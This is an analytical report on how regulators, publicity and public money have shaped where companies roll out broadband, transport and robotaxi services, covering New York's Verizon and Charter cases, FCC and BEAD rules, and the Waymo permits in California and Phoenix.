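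According to FierceTelecom's *New York City audit says Verizon failed to deliver on FiOS promise*, Verizon said it had spent $3.5 billion on the network and blamed landlords for most of the outstanding requests. Landlords can be an obstacle in a city of apartment buildings, but Verizon's list of requests did not show which buildings' owners had refused access, so the city could not check how much of the backlog this explained. Several property managers also told the auditors that Verizon wanted exclusive rights to large buildings before it would wire them. If so, a requirement meant to give residents more choice was leaving some of them with Verizon as their only provider.

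The terms of the 2020 settlement were much stricter. A household counted only if Verizon could generally provide Fios within seven days of an order. At least 125,000 of the 500,000 households had to be in 11 districts with low incomes, few providers or many Covid cases, including Brownsville, Hunts Point and South Jamaica, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Holds Verizon Accountable* (2020). Verizon also had to wire every public housing building and report its progress each quarter, and the city promised to publish the list of newly eligible households.

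The clearest sign that coverage has changed is in public housing. In 2016, two-thirds of the city's public housing developments had no access to Verizon's service. In June 2023, Verizon announced that all public housing residences could get Fios. The evidence for this is the company's own statement, and a repeat of the city's 2016 address sample would be more convincing.

It is also unclear how much of this the lawsuit caused. When the parties settled, a Verizon spokesman told FierceTelecom that the extra construction was already under way. Verizon might have reached some of the 500,000 households without the settlement, but it had little reason to put public housing and the 11 districts first. The settlement probably affected which households Verizon reached first more than how many it reached.

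The Public Advocate used 2022 data to argue that large gaps remained. In 17 neighbourhoods, 15 of them in the Bronx, fewer than three-quarters of blocks had speeds of at least 900 Mbps. ITIF's *New York’s Broadband Report is Driven by Ideology, Not Evidence* (2026) called the data selective and stale. The criticism is fair on this point, because Verizon had until July 2023 to finish.

Philadelphia's 2009 franchise required Verizon to offer Fios to every resident by February 2016. Verizon then said it had complied except where the contract allowed exceptions. The City of Philadelphia's *City Announces Results of Verification of Verizon FIOS Cable Deployment* (2016) put those exceptions at 125,330 households, nearly a fifth of the city's roughly 670,000 homes.

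### Free Wi-Fi paid for by advertising

New York tried a different kind of build-out requirement in 2014, when it gave the CityBridge consortium the exclusive right to replace the city's payphones with LinkNYC kiosks. The kiosks offer free Wi-Fi and phone calls and show advertisements on their side screens. CityBridge promised the city $500 million from the advertising over 12 years. In effect, advertising revenue from busy streets would pay for kiosks on quiet ones.

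CityBridge installed most of its kiosks in the parts of Manhattan where advertising was worth most. It met its revenue forecast only once between 2014 and 2019, then stopped installing kiosks, saying it had run out of money. In 2018 the city's technology commissioner said that many of the missing kiosks were meant for low-income neighbourhoods. By 2019 CityBridge owed the city $60 million, and state auditors later concluded that the city had not monitored or enforced the contract properly.

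The contract's weak point was the order of installation. A company allowed to build in the most profitable places first can collect most of the benefit, then ask for new terms before building in the rest. The city renegotiated twice. If the contract had required one kiosk in a poorer district for every one in central Manhattan, CityBridge might still have run short of money, but the shortage would have affected both areas.

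### Charter's merger with Time Warner Cable

A regulator has more leverage when a company needs its permission. Charter needed approval from New York's Public Service Commission to buy Time Warner Cable in a $56.7 billion deal. The commission agreed in January 2016 on condition that Charter extend its network past another 145,000 homes and businesses with poor service or none within four years of the merger (New York Public Service Commission, 2019).

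Charter repeatedly missed its interim targets. Fortune (2018) reported that the commission also found Charter was trying to count homes in ineligible areas such as New York City, although Charter rejected the charges. In June 2018 the commission fined Charter $2 million. A month later, it revoked its approval of the merger, a decision that would have forced Charter to sell the business it had bought in the state.

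Charter had passed about 65,000 homes when it settled in 2019 and agreed to complete the original 145,000. The commission estimated that compliance would cost the company more than $600 million, over twice the value it had placed on the condition in 2016, according to Next TV's *NY Public Service Commission Approves Charter Settlement*. Charter also paid $12 million for further broadband projects.

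That works out at more than $4,100 for each address. In the earlier fibre example, a subscriber is worth $2,500 after connection, so a company spending this much would lose money even if every household signed up. Few companies would have built to these homes voluntarily. The 65,000 addresses are therefore better evidence that a duty changed where companies built than anything in the Verizon case, where many of the unserved homes were in dense neighbourhoods and may have been profitable.

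The size of the penalty seems to have been decisive. A $2 million fine is about a third of 1% of the cost of construction, so Charter would have saved money by paying it and stopping work. Losing the merger in New York would have cost far more. However, a regulator can use this threat only when a company wants to merge, and it has to be willing to break up a working business if the company still doesn't comply.

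In March 2026 New York approved another Charter deal, the purchase of Cox, on the condition that the company make $100 million of network upgrades, Broadband Breakfast's *New York Approves Charter-Cox Deal* (2026) reported. A spending target avoids arguments about which homes count, but on its own it does not determine who gets better service.

### The federal rule on digital discrimination

Unlike a build-out requirement, a ban on discrimination lets a company choose where to build, as long as it does not choose on forbidden grounds. Congress passed such a ban for broadband in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. Section 60506 required the FCC to adopt rules for equal access, including rules to prevent discrimination based on income, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. The FCC also had to take technical and economic feasibility into account.

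The FCC adopted its rule in 2023 by three votes to two. The rule covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, so a company could break it without meaning to. If a policy left a protected group with worse internet access, the company had to prove that genuine technical or economic problems justified the policy. The rule applied to internet providers and anyone else who affected access, including contractors and owners of infrastructure. The FCC could investigate complaints and impose fines.

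Under that rule, the company in the fibre example could still have skipped a mostly Black neighbourhood with an expected take-up of 30%, because building there would lose money, but it would have had to show and defend its forecast. This was the rule's most important practical effect, since outsiders almost never see these forecasts.

Industry groups challenged the rule in six appeals courts, and the Eighth Circuit heard the combined case. On 6 May 2026 its three judges unanimously struck down the whole rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule*, an analysis by a US law firm, explains the court's two grounds:

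- **Unintended effects.** The judges compared Section 60506 with civil rights laws that the Supreme Court has read as covering disparate impact. Two of those laws, on employment, forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person, which is language about results. Section 60506 has no such phrase. The FCC argued that its instruction to "prevent" discrimination was broad enough, but the court considered discrimination an intentional act, so preventing it did not extend to accidents.
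- **Companies other than internet providers.** The court found that the statute concerns only providers and their subscribers. The FCC therefore had no authority over landlords, contractors and others who affect access indirectly.

Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement, so the Eighth Circuit decided for itself what Section 60506 meant, which made the case harder for the FCC.

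The statute is still in force, and the court said the FCC had "an unfinished obligation" to write new rules, which would have to concentrate on intentional discrimination by internet providers. Until then the FCC has no rule to enforce. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge said the agency was left with "a tool that catches almost nothing". Lawyers involved in the case expected little enforcement under the FCC's current chairman, Brendan Carr, whatever the court decided, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC’s Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026).

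He may be right about race, because companies rarely write down a racial motive. It is less clear whether he is right about income, because a new rule could treat avoiding a poor neighbourhood that would have been profitable as intentional discrimination. Companies would reply that they were responding to demand, not income.

Nobody can say whether the 2023 rule would have changed where companies built, because the FCC never enforced it against anyone. Carr, who had voted against it, said in the FCC's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era ‘Digital Equity Rules’* (2026) that it "only made it harder" for providers to close the digital divide. Fear of a future case could have had that effect. But the Fiber Broadband Association counted a record 10.3 million homes newly passed by fibre in 2024, and the rule was in force for most of that year. This suggests that any harm was small compared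 with the other forces driving investment, though companies might have built even more without the rule.

### Green taxis, scooters and wheelchair vans

Transport regulators can change a rollout faster than broadband regulators because vehicles can be moved to new areas. New York created its green taxis in 2013 for the parts of the city where yellow taxis seldom went. According to the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, about 95% of yellow-taxi pick-ups were in Manhattan below 96th Street or at the two main airports. Green taxis could drop passengers anywhere but could not pick up street hails at the airports or in Manhattan south of East 96th and West 110th Streets.

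The rule worked by removing drivers' best alternative, without requiring them to serve any particular street. If, for illustration, a driver could make $35 an hour in Midtown and $25 in the Bronx, working in the Bronx would become a reasonable choice only once the driver was not allowed to pick up in Midtown. The rule also led to empty miles, because a green taxi that dropped someone in Midtown had to leave without taking a street hail.

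At first the rule greatly changed where taxis picked people up. The commission's trip records show about 1.8 million green-taxi trips in May 2015, nearly 60,000 a day. Many began in northern Manhattan and the parts of Brooklyn and Queens closest to Manhattan, so drivers still favoured the busiest places open to them. Then Uber and Lyft, whose drivers could work anywhere in the city, took most of the business. In January 2023 green taxis made fewer than 70,000 trips, about 96% fewer than in May 2015. Residents may not have lost much, since many had switched to the apps. But the rule did not protect green-taxi owners' income in the territory it gave them.

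Cities have set more direct rules for shared electric scooters, which people unlock with a phone and leave on the pavement. Anne Brown, Amanda Howell and Hana Creger reviewed 239 scooter and bike-share programmes in *Mobility for the People* (2022) and found that about 60% had some requirement meant to make access fairer. In a four-month trial in 2018, Portland, Oregon, required each of three companies to put 100 scooters, or a fifth of its fleet if that was fewer, in East Portland every day. East Portland is poorer than the rest of the city and has roughly a quarter of the city's people.

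Portland's evaluation counted about 700,000 trips, and about 44,000 of them, or 6%, began in East Portland. The requirement to place scooters there covered up to 300 of about 2,000, or 15%. If the companies complied in full, the average scooter there made less than half as many trips as one elsewhere. The requirement probably put scooters where there would otherwise have been very few, and 44,000 trips is not a trivial number. But it did not add bike lanes or shorten journeys, and the companies had to pay for scooters that stood idle more often.

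California took a third approach to serving wheelchair users, whom ordinary Uber and Lyft cars often cannot carry. Since July 2019, ride-hailing companies have owed the state 10 cents for every trip. A company can instead spend the money on wheelchair-accessible rides if it meets the state's standards for response times. Otherwise the money goes into a fund for local transport providers.

The fee gives companies a reason to offer accessible vans, but not a duty to offer them everywhere, and neither Uber nor Lyft has done so. It is also small. Ten million ordinary trips raise $1 million, and if each accessible ride costs $50 more than the passenger pays, that covers 20,000 of them, or one for every 500 ordinary trips. (The $50 is illustrative.)

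Response times can be a misleading test of such a scheme. If 100 people request a van and only 20 get one, each in 15 minutes, the average response time is 15 minutes even though 80 people got no van. California requires better figures from companies running robotaxi pilots, which must report how many accessible rides passengers requested, how many they received, and how many failed because no vehicle was available or the operator refused, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

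### California's robotaxi goals have no targets

California's rules for robotaxis set goals for poorer neighbourhoods but don't require companies to serve them. Two state agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company's cars may operate without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

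The CPUC created its programme for paid rides in 2020. *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (Shiroma, 2020) set four goals, including improving transport options for everyone, "particularly for disadvantaged communities and low-income communities". The CPUC planned to measure progress by collecting data, including where trips start and end and how well companies serve disadvantaged communities. It did not set a minimum number of trips, a maximum wait or a deadline.

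The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that companies offering paid rides report every trip on its own row, with postcode and census tract, and include requests they did not fulfil. A researcher with the full files could compare failed requests in rich and poor tracts, which is almost impossible for Uber and Lyft. The 2024 decision added requirements to report the time and place of individual incidents and details of cars that stop when they should be moving.

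Waymo has claimed confidentiality for portions of all 18 of its reports on paid service, starting with the one for spring 2022. In August 2026 the CPUC still described every one of those claims as "under review", and it withholds the disputed fields from the public in the meantime. Waymo has a plausible commercial interest in hiding where its demand is strongest, since a rival could use the information. But a four-year-old trip count for a census tract would be of little use to a competitor in a market that has grown so much.

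The regulator therefore learns far more from the reporting rule than the public does. The CPUC could use the data to set a permit condition, but has not. The rule's effect on coverage cannot be measured, because Waymo has not explained why it moved its boundary in Los Angeles.

### Waymo's 2026 approval and San Diego's objection

The August 2026 approval shows how little the choice of neighbourhoods matters in the permit process. The DMV had already approved the larger driving area in November 2025. Waymo then sent the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan, and staff only had to decide whether the plan met existing rules. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) approved the plan after about six and a half months. Waymo may now serve a much larger part of California, but the approval doesn't require it to serve any of that area.

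Of the 31 organisations and individuals that first responded, 29 supported the expansion. They included groups for blind people, chambers of commerce and charities working with poorer residents. The two objections came from San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi advisory committee. The agency feared that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trams, as had happened to transport in San Francisco during a power cut. It also expected Waymo to harm the taxi trade, and it wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether robotaxis operate there.

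CPUC staff rejected both protests without deciding whether they were right. The commission had declined in 2020 to give cities a veto, which Waymo argued would create a patchwork of local rules. Staff cannot reopen a commission decision when they review a safety plan. They referred San Diego to Rulemaking 25-08-013, the open proceeding where the commission is reconsidering its robotaxi policy and could add a coverage requirement, publish more data or give cities more power.

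San Diego's city council voted unanimously in September to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). In *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, Murga (2026) reported in November that local transport officials had renewed the demand after Waymo was banned from California's freeways and after an incident at a San Diego trolley station. A lasting freeway ban would make distant suburbs less attractive for Waymo to serve.

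Local control could help the neighbourhoods that companies leave out, but San Diego is mainly asking for the power to limit a service it already has. A city with a veto could demand that Waymo include its poorer districts, or it could keep the company out to protect its taxi drivers, as the Minneapolis council tried to do. One city's refusal would also affect residents of neighbouring cities who want to travel there.

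### Amazon's delivery maps

Publicity changed a company's behaviour faster than any of these rules did. In April 2016 Bloomberg mapped the postcodes where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to Prime subscribers. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. In Boston, the service area surrounded but excluded Roxbury, a mostly Black neighbourhood.

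Amazon said it did not consider race and had chosen areas by their number of Prime members and distance to its warehouses. That is selective entry, and Amazon's explanation may well be true. But distance could not explain why Roxbury was left out, because Amazon already delivered on every side of it. Within days of the article, after politicians complained, Amazon said it would add Roxbury. It soon promised the same for the Bronx and Chicago's South Side.

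No law required any of this, and the conditions would be hard to reproduce. The maps were easy to read, the company sold to the public and cared about its reputation, and adding a neighbourhood in the middle of an existing route cost very little. Bad publicity about AT&T's network in Cleveland did not have the same effect, probably because each new street needed construction. A robotaxi company is somewhere in between, since it could add a neighbouring district fairly cheaply but would need more cars to serve it well.

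Publicity also depends on data the public can see. Anyone could look up a postcode on Amazon's website. A journalist could repeat Bloomberg's exercise for a robotaxi service because the app shows its boundary, but the app doesn't show other riders' waits or refused requests.

### Do duties reduce investment?

Industry groups argue that duties to serve discourage companies from investing at all. *The Consumer Welfare Cost of Cable "Build-out" Rules* (2005), by George Ford, Thomas Koutsky and Lawrence Spiwak, makes the economic case. A company that must wire too many unprofitable districts may stay out of the city altogether. Residents of the profitable districts then lose a competitor, and residents of the others gain nothing. In 2007 the FCC found this argument persuasive enough to restrict local build-out requirements for new cable companies.

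Ohio's experience suggests the opposite. Freeing AT&T from any duty to wire whole cities brought some residents a competitor, but left about two-thirds of the company's blocks in Cleveland without the upgrade. New York kept the duty, and Verizon still came, spent billions and reached 2.2 million households before the lawsuit. The comparison is loose because New York is far denser and richer than Cleveland and Verizon used a different technology.

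In both New York cases, the company had already decided that what it stood to gain was worth the duty. Verizon wanted the country's largest city as a market, and Charter wanted a merger worth nearly a hundred times what the condition cost. The cases show that a duty need not drive companies away from a very valuable market, but not how many companies considered a similar duty in a smaller city and never applied.

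The best evidence for the industry's argument comes from a rule about price. New York State's Affordable Broadband Act requires large providers to offer low-income households a plan for $15 a month, or a faster one for $20. When the law took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state. Some households lost an option because of a law meant to help them. But the big cable and fibre companies stayed, and their low-income customers gained a legal right to a cheap plan.

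The difference is probably how much each company stood to lose by leaving. AT&T delivered its home service over mobile masts that it needed for phones anyway, so it lost little by withdrawing. A cable company cannot move its network to another state. Robotaxi companies are closer to AT&T's position, since they can move their cars to a city with no coverage requirement. A strict requirement would therefore be more likely to drive a company out of a small city than out of Los Angeles or the Bay Area, where Waymo would give up far more by leaving.

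## Does public money reach the places companies skip?

Public money has brought services to places that companies skipped, most clearly in the 1930s, when government loans helped electrify American farms. The record for broadband is weaker. In one large federal programme, companies defaulted on more than a third of the addresses they had promised to serve.

A government can pay a company to build, help customers with their bills, or supply the service itself. As in the earlier fibre example, some of the money goes to companies and households that did not need it, so the amount spent is a poor measure of success.

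### Electricity for American farms

In 1930 almost every major US city and town had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a 1925 estimate that a mile of power line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in rural areas.

In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money for rural power lines. It charged about 3% interest over 25 years, when similar loans usually cost 6%. Many private utilities did not apply, because they expected the REA's rules on electricity prices to make projects unprofitable. About 90% of the money went to co-operatives.

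*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) puts the typical REA loan at $230,000 for 250 miles of line and 800 customers, or about $288 per customer. Repaying $288 in equal instalments over 25 years costs about $22.50 a year at 6% interest and $16.50 at 3%. The paper values the subsidy at 18% to 26% of the loan. Borrowers repaid nearly everything, so the final cost to taxpayers was low. The REA's engineers also cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850.

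By 1940 these loans had connected more than 956,000 farms and more than doubled the number with electricity. Private lines were spreading too, so some of those farms would probably have got power later without the loans. To estimate the loans' effect, Kitchens and Fishback studied changes during the 1930s in 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, only some of which received REA loans. They adjusted for earlier conditions, other federal spending and distance from the existing grid.

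Counties with more lending had higher crop output and smaller falls in land values, but the effect on shops and factories was small. Kitchens and Fishback found no sign that the counties that later received loans had already been improving faster than others in the 1920s.

They had to adjust for distance because the REA preferred projects near existing lines, where electricity was cheaper to deliver and borrowers were more likely to repay. The loans reached places that companies had skipped, starting with those that were cheaper to serve.

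Lewis and Severnini made a different comparison, using the large power plants that opened between 1930 and 1960. Utilities chose the sites based mainly on cost and city demand, so a rural county near a new plant got electricity sooner for reasons that had little to do with its prospects. Lewis and Severnini estimate that the average rural household would have paid 24% of a year's income for access, and that the benefits exceeded the cost even with fewer than four farms per mile of line.

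Counties that got electricity early had 15% more people by 2000 than similar counties that got it late, even though both had been electrified for decades. Some of the early counties' growth may have come at the expense of the late ones, but the gap is still good evidence that a temporary delay can have lasting effects.

Forecasts of demand had also been too low. In a trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928, eight farms used 50% more electricity than expected, though they had free use of appliances that most farmers had to buy. From 1934 the federal government offered cheap credit for appliances and wiring, and Lewis and Severnini think this partly explains the large gains.

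### Auction winners that never built

The FCC awarded money from its Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) through a reverse auction, in which the company that asks for the smallest subsidy wins (Benton Institute, *New Dataset Reveals Impact of RDOF Defaults on Each State*). The winners were due to receive $9.2 billion over ten years for serving about 5.2 million homes and businesses. Defaults have since affected about 38% of both the money and the locations, or nearly two million addresses, according to GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog.

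Broadband Breakfast's *What Happens to the Estimated $2.8 Billion in RDOF Defaults?* attributed most of the lost money, nearly $2.5 billion, to three bidders: LTD Broadband, SpaceX and Starry. The FCC rejected LTD Broadband and SpaceX in 2022 because it doubted they could deliver what they had promised.

A reverse auction tends to pick the most optimistic bidder. Suppose an area needs a subsidy of $1,000 a home, and five companies bid their estimates of $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,400. The average estimate is correct, but the $600 bidder wins and is then $400 a home short.

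Optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier FCC reverse auction, the Connect America Fund Phase II, lost less than 2% of its planned locations to defaults. Stricter checks on bidders before the RDOF auction might have prevented many of its failures.

A failed bid can leave residents worse off than no bid, because other programmes usually avoid addresses that a company has already committed to serve, so that taxpayers don't pay twice. Most RDOF winners had until 2027 or 2028 to build. GAO expects that any other federal programme that reaches the defaulted addresses will probably do so after those dates.

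### BEAD and its 2025 rules

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) is the largest US grant scheme for broadband. Congress provided $42.45 billion for it in 2021. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divides the money among the states, which choose companies to build the networks. The original rules gave priority to projects that ran fibre all the way to the customer.

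NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) ended that preference. Any technology could compete for priority if it offered 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 for uploads, had a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds, and could easily be made faster later. States had to choose the combination of projects that cost the programme least. They could consider network speed and similar qualities only for bids within 15% of the cheapest. If a satellite company asked for $1,500 a home, for example, a fibre company asking for $1,700 could win on quality, but one asking for $6,000 could not.

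NTIA's main argument was about cost. Its most striking example was Nevada, whose earlier plan had included 24 project areas costing at least $100,000 per address.

By late August 2026 NTIA had approved every state's plan. The states will spend $18.2 billion to connect 3.79 million locations, 63% by fibre and 22% by satellite, as Neenan reported in *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (2026). Most of the rest will get fixed wireless. The average grant is about $4,800 per location.

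The mix varies a lot between states. In California, 53% of locations will get fibre, at an average cost of $5,234 in federal money and $3,178 from the company, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026). NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026) puts New York's share at only 27%, yet the grants there average about $5,400. New York's remaining addresses may be expensive to reach with any technology.

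NTIA estimated that the new plans would cost about $21 billion less than the old ones. Some of this is a real saving, but the states are also buying a different product. Satellite internet was already nominally on sale almost everywhere, so for the roughly 830,000 satellite locations, the grants mainly pay for reserved capacity and a duty to connect customers within ten business days of a request. Some members of Congress and researchers worry that wireless and satellite networks will meet future needs less well than fibre.

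NTIA had already approved three states' plans under the old rules, and the change made those states wait about 11 months or longer for a second approval. Companies received their first construction money in February 2026, and GAO reports an expected completion date of 2030 or later.

In September 2026 NTIA announced another round of broadband grants for addresses that the first had missed, including some where companies had defaulted under other programmes (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Researchers thought about a million eligible locations remained, and NTIA's tentative figures covered about half of them (Neenan, *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*, 2026). In October the Vernonburg Group, a consultancy, estimated that reaching the remaining 900,000 locations would cost another $5.3 billion, about a quarter of the leftover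 money.

States received lists of tentatively eligible addresses in November and have about three months to settle challenges to them (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026). At the end of September, they were still waiting to hear how they could spend the rest of the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

It is too early to measure what BEAD has changed, because companies have only begun to build. Some of the money may pay for construction that would have happened anyway. *Vernonburg Estimates 900K Remaining BEAD Locations, $5.3 Billion in Extra Deployment Costs* (Neenan, 2026) cites an analysis that found networks had already reached 20% of locations in 69% of BEAD project areas. That figure does not show who paid for those networks, or whether their owners would have extended them without a grant.

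BEAD may also repeat some of RDOF's failures. Panellists at an industry conference considered defaults almost certain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *BEAD Faces Supply Chain Spike and Near-Certain Defaults* (2026). RDOF winners can spend their subsidy on running a network as well as building it, but BEAD grants pay for construction, and companies must promise that for at least ten years they won't take other federal money to build or run the same connections. If revenue doesn't cover running costs in a thinly populated area, a company could finish the network and then struggle to keep it running.

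### The Affordable Connectivity Program

The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) subsidised customers rather than network builders, taking up to $30 a month off a low-income household's internet bill, or up to $75 on tribal lands. Congress gave it $14.2 billion in 2021, and more than 23 million households had joined by the time it stopped taking applications in February 2024. Congress did not renew the funding, and the programme ended that June.

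People disagreed about how many recipients were new to broadband. In an FCC survey from early 2024, 68% of respondents said they had previously had inconsistent internet service or none, a broad category that includes people who already paid for a connection some of the time. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz complained in 2023 that most of the money had gone to households that already had broadband.

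A $30 monthly discount costs $360 a year per household. If only a fifth of recipients are online because of the discount, the government spends $1,800 a year for each extra household online, compared with about $530 if 68% are.

A survey of households' past broadband use can't give either figure directly, because some households that already had broadband would have cancelled it without the discount, perhaps after losing a job, and some that were offline would have subscribed anyway.

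Charter, which had about five million customers on the ACP, lost 149,000 internet customers in the second quarter of 2024 and largely blamed the end of the discount. That loss is equal to about 3% of its ACP customers, which suggests that most could keep paying, at least at first. But the full effect may have taken longer to appear, and Charter offered some customers other deals to keep them. Customers who stayed may also have cut back on other things, so the discount could have helped them even if they would have been online without it.

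BEAD's leftover $21 billion would give 23 million households a $30 monthly discount for about two and a half years. People at NTIA's listening sessions in 2026 raised affordability as one possible use of the money, but NTIA has not approved it.

### New York's cheap plans

New York's Affordable Broadband Act puts the cost on providers. Large companies must offer low-income households plans priced at $15 for at least 25 Mbps or $20 for at least 200 Mbps. The $20 price is what a household would have paid for a $50 plan with the ACP discount. The law does not depend on money from Congress, but it can lead a company to withdraw service, as AT&T did with its wireless home internet.

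It is hard to say how many people the law has brought online since it took effect in January 2025, because a count of subscribers to the cheap plans would include existing customers who switched from more expensive ones. Comparing the change in low-income take-up in New York with the change in neighbouring states, where the ACP ended at the same time but no such law took effect, would be a better test.

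A price limit can also make a company less willing to build. In the earlier fibre example, a subscriber was worth $2,500 after connection. Suppose a subscriber on a cheap plan is worth only $1,000. In a neighbourhood with 50% take-up, the company would have earned $250 per home passed, but it loses $125 per home if half of its subscribers move to the cheap plan. Even if the lower price attracts another 10% of households, it still loses $25 per home. A price limit therefore works best where the network already exists.

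NTIA's 2025 rules for BEAD, by contrast, forbid states to set the price of the low-cost plan that companies receiving grants must still offer. They also replace the ACP's eligibility rules with those of Lifeline, an older federal discount with a lower income limit. A household can therefore get a connection through BEAD and find that even the "low-cost" plan is too expensive.

### Public networks in Chattanooga and Provo

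Chattanooga, Tennessee, has the best-known public fibre network in the United States. Its city-owned electricity company, EPB, began offering speeds of 1,000 Mbps to every home and business in its territory in 2010. EPB paid for the network with borrowed money and a federal grant of about $111 million for modernising the electricity grid.

Bento Lobo, an economist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, estimated in 2020 that the network had produced $2.69 billion in benefits and about 9,500 jobs over ten years. The estimate includes savings from shorter power cuts, because EPB also uses the fibre to control its grid. It is a careful account of possible benefits, but it does not compare Chattanooga with a similar city that had no public network, so some of those jobs might have come anyway.

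Comcast already sold broadband in Chattanooga, so EPB gave many residents a faster second option. The public network made more difference to coverage in outlying areas, because EPB built throughout its electricity territory. Tennessee law does not let it sell internet service outside that territory. Since 2020, EPB and the local schools have also offered free home internet to pupils from low-income families, which removes the price barrier that remains after a network is built.

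Provo, Utah, did much worse. The city borrowed about $39 million in 2004 to build a fibre network called iProvo. State law required the city to sell capacity to private internet companies instead of directly to residents, and the network did not earn enough to repay the debt. Provo sold it in 2008 to a company that could not keep up its payments, then sold it to Google for $1 in 2013.

Residents still had to repay the bonds through a charge of $5.35 a month on their utility bills, whether or not they used the network. Google upgraded the service, so the fibre remained useful, but the public had paid for a network that a private company then owned.

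Many cities besides Provo have had trouble with their network debts. In a 2022 study, Christopher Yoo, Jesse Lambert and Timothy Pfenninger found that 87% of the municipal fibre networks they examined were not earning enough to repay their debt on time. A public network can be worthwhile without making a profit, especially if it serves places that companies won't. But someone has to cover the loss, and in Provo that included people who never subscribed.

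### Subsidised Waymo rides in Phoenix

Public money can also pay for rides. Valley Metro, the Phoenix area's transit agency, runs a programme called RideChoice that subsidises taxi, Uber and Lyft trips for disabled people and those aged 65 or over. From September 2019 to March 2020, it also let some of them use Waymo in an area of about 100 square miles in the region's south-eastern suburbs.

Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021) recruited 72 people for *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* and got usable answers from 51 before the trial. Only 35 answered during it and 39 afterwards. They planned a control group of 25 but could not recruit enough people, so they used nine participants who never used Waymo as the control group instead.

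Participants liked the service. Among those who used both kinds of ride, 70% strongly agreed that Waymo was safe, compared with 29% for the usual options. They also used Waymo much more than the alternatives between midnight and 6 a.m. During the trial, 59% said they were taking more RideChoice trips than before, but that survey had 35 respondents, so this is at most 21 people.

Price may explain some of the extra trips. A Waymo ride cost $3 at any distance, while other RideChoice rides cost $3 for the first eight miles and $2 for each mile after that, so a 12-mile trip cost $3 with Waymo and $11 with a taxi. Waymo's *Addressing transit mobility gaps* describes the rides as costing the same as other RideChoice options, which was true only for trips of up to eight miles. To separate the effects of the technology and the discount, Valley Metro would have needed to charge the same fare for both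 services.

The trial reached people with modest incomes, since 70% of Waymo's participants reported a household income of $50,000 or less. But they were volunteers and were younger on average than other RideChoice users. They had to be able to walk, own a suitable smartphone and make most of their trips within the service area. Some never used Waymo, partly because they wanted to go somewhere outside that area.

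A Waymo specialist sat in the driver's seat on every trip, so the trial could not test whether passengers would ride without one, though between 70% and 80% of respondents said they would. It also could not show how disabled passengers would manage if something went wrong with nobody else in the car. Because of the specialist's wages, the trial was not a reliable guide to what a driverless service would cost the agency.

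The closest current equivalent to the RideChoice trial is in Chandler, one of the suburbs that trial covered. In September 2025, Waymo and Via, a company that runs on-demand public transport, announced that Waymo's driverless cars would join Chandler Flex, the city's public ride service. Chandler Flex is open to all residents, so this is more a test of whether driverless cars can serve as ordinary public transport than a repeat of the earlier trial. The city could learn much more than Valley Metro did if it published the subsidy per ride and asked passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

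### What each household costs

GAO decided against comparing federal programmes by cost per location because they pay for different things. For example, one $40 million award in Alaska will connect only 34 addresses, or nearly $1.2 million each, but most of the project's cost is for an undersea cable that will improve service for about 4,000 people. The figures below are therefore better for seeing what each programme buys than for ranking the programmes.

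| Programme | Public cost | What the money buys | Evidence on what would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REA loans | About $4,500 lent per customer in 2010 prices, including a subsidy worth about $810 to $1,170 | Power lines, with nearly all loans repaid | Good: two studies with comparison counties |
| RDOF | About $1,800 per location over ten years, where the award still stands | Building and running a network | Weak, and 38% of planned locations hit by defaults |
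| BEAD | About $4,800 per location | Construction, or reserved satellite capacity | Too early to measure |
| ACP | $360 a year per household | A lower bill | Disputed: $530 to $1,800 a year per extra household online if 68% or 20% would otherwise be offline |
| New York's price law | Little public spending; providers bear the cost | A lower bill | No good estimate of new subscribers |
| Phoenix trial | Subsidy per Waymo ride not among the main findings | Rides at a flat $3 fare | Weak: small, self-selected group and no proper control |

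Building grants and bill subsidies solve different problems. Spending another $4,800 on construction won't help a household that already has fibre on its street but cannot afford $50 a month. The same sum would take $30 a month off its bill for more than 13 years. A discount is useless to a farm that no network reaches until someone builds a connection. A place that is both poor and expensive to reach needs both kinds of help, as farmers had in the 1930s, when they could borrow for both the power line and the appliances.

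## AI delivered over the internet: does the pattern carry over?

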